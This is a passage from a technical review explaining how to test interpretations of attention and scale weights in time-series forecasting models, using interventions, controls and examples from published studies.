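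To test a causal claim about the model, an analyst would change the readings of sensor A, hold all other inputs fixed and check whether the forecast for sensor B changes, then repeat the test in the other direction. Testing a causal claim about the plant would require changing the plant itself, such as by opening a valve, and seeing which measurements respond. The water-treatment data suit this second test because the attacks were deliberate changes with known targets and times. Researchers could learn the attention map from normal operation and test whether it predicts which components respond to each attack, and in what order.

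Such interventions are rare in most sensor networks. Readings from two air-quality sensors beside the same motorway will rise and fall together, and each may be useful for forecasting the other, although neither sensor affects the other's readings. A time lag between readings doesn't prove that conditions at one place affect those at another either. The Los Angeles road sensor that recorded a change in speed 30 minutes early might show congestion spreading along the road, or the evening rush might reach that place first. An unplanned closure of one road would help distinguish these explanations, because traffic at that sensor would change while the usual rush hour continued elsewhere.

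## How to test a reading of scale weights

Claims about a trained forecasting model are much easier to test than claims about the world. An analyst can rarely close a road to see how traffic elsewhere responds, but anyone with the model can change its inputs or its attention weights and run it again. However, several different changes look like tests of the same claim, and they can give different results.

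### Start with one claim about one output

"Slow changes drive the forecast" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies the output, the change to the input and the comparison: "For forecasts 24 hours ahead at sensor 12, removing fluctuations slower than three days changes the forecast more, on average, than removing the faster ones." Akamatsu and Yamanaka asked a similarly narrow question, whether the hour with the most attention matched the hour of peak demand.

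Before running the test, the analyst should decide how large a difference, in the units of the forecast, would matter and what result would count against the claim. The test should use windows that were not used to train the model.

The right test also depends on whether the claim is about periods or particular times. *FreqLens* (2026) points out that methods that credit individual time steps cannot directly identify periodic patterns. For example, a high score for the value from 24 hours ago could reflect a daily cycle or one unusual hour. The test therefore needs to remove whatever the claim is about, whether that is slow changes or the data from last Tuesday.

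### Three interventions

The analyst can change the scale weights in the trained model, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the forecast changes. The new weights should still sum to one, as they did when Joshi and Hauskrecht masked the most attended variables.

The analyst can also remove information from the input. To remove a band of frequencies, the analyst uses a Fourier transform to write the window as a sum of waves, drops the waves in that band and adds up the rest. To remove a stretch of time, the analyst replaces those hours with typical values or with readings from another week. The model then recomputes every scale from the altered readings, so a slow change disappears from the hourly values as well as from the weekly means. This shows whether the forecast depends on that information, whichever branch carries it.

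Finally, the analyst can retrain the model without the scale to see whether the task requires it. In M2Patch, which has fixed softmax weights, the need for the coarser scales depended on the dataset. *Structured Latent Space Modeling over Multi-Scale Temporal Patches for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) reports that keeping only the finest scale raised the error by less than 1% on weather data, 15.6% on illness counts and 18.5% on one traffic dataset.

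Researchers also use retraining to test rankings of inputs. When they delete inputs from a trained model's data, accuracy may drop because the inputs were important or because the model had never seen data with such deletions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes how the method in its title avoids this ambiguity by training a new model on data with the same inputs deleted. But *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that the method measures importance for a model's accuracy rather than for any specific prediction, and that combinations of other variables may replace the deleted ones.

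### A worked disagreement

The following example is illustrative. A model forecasts particle levels 24 hours ahead, measured as deviations from the long-run average. Let S be the slow level of the past weeks and F the latest reading's departure from it. The model has learned these readouts and weights:

- hourly branch: S + 0.5F, with a weight of 0.2
- daily branch: S, with a weight of 0.8

The forecast is therefore 0.2(S + 0.5F) + 0.8S = S + 0.1F. If S is 10 and F is 4, the readouts are 12 and 10, and the forecast is 10.4. A reader sees the weight of 0.8 and concludes that the forecast depends mainly on slow changes.

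| Intervention | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | – |
| Give the hourly branch all the weight | 12.0 | +1.6 |
| Remove the slow level from the readings | 0.4 | −10.0 |
| Retrain without the daily branch | 10.4 | 0 |

Changing the weights has a modest effect on the forecast because the two branches nearly agree. This result correctly shows that the division of weight explains little of the forecast.

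Taking out the slow level, S, eliminates almost the whole forecast, because both branches use it. The reader's conclusion about slow changes is therefore correct, but the weight was not evidence for it. S contributes its full value to the forecast however the model divides its weight between the branches. If the weights were reversed, removing S would still lower the forecast by exactly 10.

Retraining changes nothing because the hourly values already contain the slow level, so a new hourly branch can learn to return S + 0.1F by itself. An engineer deciding whether to keep the daily branch needs this result. The result would be different if the daily branch received a longer history than the hourly one.

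The result of an intervention also depends on whether the analyst rescales the remaining weight. If the analyst sets the daily weight to zero without raising the hourly weight to one, the forecast falls to 2.4. Most of that drop comes from the weights now adding up to 0.2, not from losing information in the daily branch that the hourly branch lacked.

Measuring how much of the slow information passes through the daily branch takes a different test. The analyst can run the model on readings without the slow level, then put back the daily branch's original readout of 10. The forecast rises from 0.4 to 8.4, which restores 8 of the missing 10 units. The weight of 0.8 happens to give the right share here because S has the same coefficient in both readouts.

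*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) applies this method, called patching, to larger forecasters. It shuffles 16-step chunks of the input, restores one component's original output and measures how far the forecast recovers. According to the paper, the other activations in deeper layers have drifted from their values in the original run, so combining them with the restored output may give later layers inputs unlike any they saw in training.

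### Controls for the weights

A change in the forecast means little without a comparison. The simplest control is to make all the weights equal, which tests whether it matters that they are uneven. Giving every window the average weights tests whether it matters that the weights change from window to window. Using the weights from another window, chosen at random, keeps their values realistic but breaks their connection with the input. If the model forecasts just as well with those weights, knowing why a window received its original weights explains little about the model's accuracy.

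*No Scale Left Behind* (2026) includes two such controls for a model that detects anomalies in time series, a task related to forecasting. Equal weights gave a detection score of 0.5356, while the best learned weighting scored 0.5349. A version trained with weights computed from random noise scored 0.5347, against 0.5346 for the version that used four statistics of the window. The paper concludes that the learned weighting is unnecessary in this design, which aligns the scales before combining them. Someone could still have plotted the learned weights and interpreted them, even though they did not improve detection.

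Tests that remove inputs also need a random comparison. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) describes such a test for an influenza forecaster with a 36-week window. It masks the three most attended weeks, three random weeks and the three least attended weeks, and repeats the test with between one and twelve weeks. With only three time scales, the analyst can remove each one in turn instead of choosing at random.

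*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) warns that a model retrained without highly ranked inputs can still be unexpectedly accurate. It recommends a second test that deletes the lowest-ranked inputs first. If the ranking is good, the model retrained without the low-ranked inputs should be the more accurate of the two.

All these tests need several training runs, since results can vary between runs as much as they did in the Panama study. Scale weights are easy to compare because the scales have the same labels in every run. If the weights differ between runs but removing slow changes always has the same effect, the model's dependence on those changes is stable.

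### Controls for the data

In synthetic data, the analyst knows which scale drives the future. One could generate two datasets whose histories both contain a fast wave and a slow wave. The future would depend only on the fast wave in the first dataset and only on the slow wave in the second. If models trained on the two datasets both give more weight to the coarse branch at long horizons, the weights don't identify the driving scale.

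Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, notes that real datasets rarely show which time points drive a prediction, and that researchers keep writing their own synthetic data generators. Baer's software package adds a known feature to a background signal and records its location, though the package is designed for classification. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (2026) adds known patterns to real series and evaluates how the explanation changes. This keeps the complexity of real data, and nobody needs to know what drove the original series.

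Even when we know what drives the data, we may not know what the model uses. A model could extract the slow wave from its hourly values and give the coarse branch little weight. The weights would then fairly describe which branch carried the information. Removing the waves from the input one at a time, before reading the weights, would show which one the model depends on.

The altered inputs should also look like real ones. Hertel and colleagues note that sampling calendar variables independently can produce a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, and that a sampled winter day can have a temperature of 30 °C. A model's response to such inputs may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

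The choice of replacement for removed inputs can change the result considerably. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) measures how much the output of clinical models changes when the most attended inputs are removed. For one model, attention scored 0.053 with neighbourhood-based replacement and 0.191 with outright removal. Across four models, outright removal gave scores 2.4 to 3.6 times as high, so scores from papers that use different replacement methods are not comparable.

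Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, try to keep altered series realistic by learning a dictionary of recurring patterns. They change the strength of one pattern and let a decoder generate the whole series, instead of cutting out time steps. The test then depends on how well the decoder reproduces real data.

### Forecasters trained to work with less input

Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to train the model to forecast with some inputs missing. SHAPformer, which Hertel and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, divides its input into groups. Each of the past seven days of electricity demand is a group, and so is each other variable, such as temperature. Training often hides some groups by blocking attention to them, so the trained model can forecast from any subset of groups without substitute values for the rest.

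This makes it possible to calculate each group's exact Shapley value by comparing the forecasts with and without that group for every subset of the other groups. The 13 groups in the demand data have 8,192 subsets, and explaining one forecast takes 0.6 seconds. The model's error on these data was about 1% higher than an ordinary transformer's.

Hertel and colleagues compared several explanations with the true importances in their synthetic data. They also measured how much each explanation varied across five training runs on the real demand data. Both columns are in percentage points.

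| Explanation | Error on synthetic data | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's variable weights | 8.04 | 5.57 |
| Transformer with KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.50 |
| Transformer with PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.75 |
| Transformer with WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.40 |
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 1.60 |

The variable weights missed the true importances and varied the most between runs. But two established methods for estimating Shapley values did no better on the synthetic data, so replacing weights with a standard alternative does not guarantee an improvement. WindowSHAP also shows that an explanation can be very stable and still be wrong about what drives the data.

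The comparison somewhat favours SHAPformer because the "true" importances are also Shapley values, calculated from the process that generated the data. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations could be valid under other assumptions.

The idea would suit multi-scale models because three time scales have only eight subsets, so an exact calculation would take eight forecasts. Hertel and colleagues suggest that designers of other architectures could also train on random subsets of the input. But the result would explain the newly trained model, not the one whose weights someone had already plotted.

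*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the input instead. Its model, IB-Forecast, subtracts each window's mean, divides by its standard deviation and removes a learned daily or weekly profile. It cuts what remains into patches of 12 steps and gives each patch a gate that is either open or closed. Only patches with open gates reach the forecasting network. The model then adds the profile and the mean back. When a gate is closed, the model treats those hours as following the usual pattern.

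In the main tests, 14% to 20% of the gates were open, and the forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best black-box model. Replacing the hard gates with gates that pass a fraction of their patch, as a softmax weight does, hardly changed the forecasting error but lowered the explanation's score from 0.96 to 0.62.

The open gates still don't explain the whole forecast. The network that sets them also receives the closed patches, so a closed patch can influence the forecast by changing which others are open. The gates also don't cover the window's mean or the usual profile. Much of a slow rise in pollution would appear in the mean, so the gates can't fully show whether that rise drives the forecast.

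### How attention scored

Zheng and colleagues also tested the explanations that other forecasting models provide. They measured how far the forecast moved when they deleted the highest-ranked inputs, and how far it moved when they kept only those inputs, both relative to the effect of deleting all the inputs. The score is the first distance minus the second, and a good explanation should score close to 1.

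| Explanation | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's attention and variable weights | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |
| Linear model's exact coefficients | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| IB-Forecast's gates | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Random ranking of IB-Forecast's inputs | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |

On ETTh1, keeping only the inputs that the Temporal Fusion Transformer's attention weights ranked highest changed its forecast 2.3 times as much as deleting all the inputs did. This is strong evidence against using those weights to select the inputs that matter. But the test used attention averaged over all forecast steps, so it doesn't show how well the weights explain any single step.

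A faithful explanation can still score low. The linear model's coefficients describe its calculation exactly, but it scored only 0.387 on ETTh1 because inputs across the whole window influence its forecast. The measure therefore gives higher scores to models that rely on few inputs, as IB-Forecast does by design. The random ranking comes from a different model, so it isn't a fair baseline for the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

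Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, included attention as a baseline for explaining MOMENT, a large pretrained forecaster. They replaced the highest-ranked past values with the dataset's mean. An explanation passed for a forecast step if replacing these values moved the forecast by a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked values did. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed.

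| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention | Integrated gradients | NVExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
| Illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 96.3 |

Attention did worse than random on two of the four datasets. On three of them, replacing the values it ranked lowest changed the forecast more than replacing the values it ranked highest. Integrated gradients, which tracks how the output responds as each input moves from a neutral value to its actual one, did far better except on the weather dataset.

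NVExplain's results also need a control that ranks past values by how recent they are. The method slides the window forward, measures how far the model's internal representation moves at each step, and adds up these distances to score each past value. Distances are never negative, so under the published formula the scores can only rise from one position to the next. Every window therefore gives the past values the same order, and the plotted example puts the most recent first. The control would pass these tests equally often, so the high pass rates may show only that recent values matter most to MOMENT.

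Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) designed CrossScaleNet to make attention more informative. In *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, they use the forecast from one scale to determine which parts of the history the other scales attend to, and combine the results into a map over past time steps. They tested the map on eight synthetic datasets with known important lags, and report that it gives a reasonable approximation but doesn't always find the exact steps.

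On real data, they kept or deleted the most attended time steps in each model. These are the results for particle pollution in Beijing:

| Share of steps | Measure | CrossScaleNet | iTransformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Change when keeping only these (lower is better) | 0.484 | 0.674 | 0.550 |
| 10% | Change when deleting these (higher is better) | 0.373 | 0.076 | 0.139 |
| 50% | Change when keeping only these | 0.389 | 0.656 | 0.203 |
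| 50% | Change when deleting these | 0.432 | 0.175 | 0.519 |

CrossScaleNet's attention was the best guide to the top 10% of steps, but PatchTST's was better for the top 50%. iTransformer is a weak comparison because its attention runs between variables rather than time steps. The tests don't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of each effect would occur whichever half of the window was deleted. They also don't cover the separate weight between zero and one that CrossScaleNet gives each scale.

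### Limits of importance scores

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency methods, which score every variable at every time step, on synthetic classification tasks where the informative regions were known. Although the models were more than 95% accurate, most combinations of model and method failed to identify importance over time. Some found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable within them. In a sensor network, such a method would find the right hour without showing which neighbouring sensor mattered.

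They also found that methods whose top-ranked inputs caused the steepest loss of accuracy when deleted usually had the lowest precision and recall. A large effect from deleting inputs therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is correct, which is a reason for caution about all the deletion scores above. They improved the maps substantially by scoring the time steps first, then the variables within the important steps.

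*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a single score per input cannot represent temporal structure. Suppose the second of two readings is, on average, 0.8 times the first. Model A's forecast equals the second reading, and Model B's equals the second reading minus 1.6 times the first. When the first reading is one unit above average, A's forecast is on average 0.8 higher and B's is 0.8 lower. A score based on the size of this shift gives the first reading the same importance in both models, although A never uses it.

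This is a sound objection to scores that consider one input at a time, but the paper's experiments support a narrower conclusion than its title. KernelSHAP and all four gradient methods correctly separated a model that ignores the first reading from one that uses it. They failed the other test, in which one reading is an exact multiple of the other and a model uses the first reading in a term that always cancels on real data. The paper counts any credit for that reading as an error, but someone worried about a faulty sensor might disagree, because the term would no longer cancel if one reading were wrong.

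The paper proposes recording a separate influence for each combination of source variable, target variable and time lag, but leaves open how to calculate those influences reliably. When there are only a few time scales, a simpler partial remedy is to remove the slow changes alone, the fast changes alone, and then both, and report all three effects. This shows whether one kind of change can substitute for the other, which a single score per scale can't show.

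### What to report beside a plot of scale weights

The caption should state what the weights multiply, whether they sum to one, and which windows and forecast steps the plot averages over. A line marking the value each weight would have if all were equal helps readers judge small differences. If the output is linear, the plot should also show the contributions next to the weights, in the units of the forecast, and state the zero point.

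The paper should then state the exact claim and report the result of the intervention that tests it, along with a control. Equal or borrowed weights test a claim about the weights, altered inputs test a claim about slow changes, and retraining tests a claim about the value of a branch. For missing data, the paper should also report the two-by-two test of readings and mask. It should report results separately for near and distant steps and for the common patterns of gaps, with the range over several training runs.

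A short caption can report all this. With invented numbers, it might read: "Mean weight of the weekly branch for 24-hour forecasts: 0.55 (range over five training runs 0.48 to 0.61; equal weights would be 0.33). 1,000 unseen windows without gaps. Average change in the forecast: 0.3 µg/m³ with equal weights, 6.2 without fluctuations slower than three days, 1.1 without faster ones." A reader could see that this model depends on slow changes and that its scale weights contribute little to that dependence.
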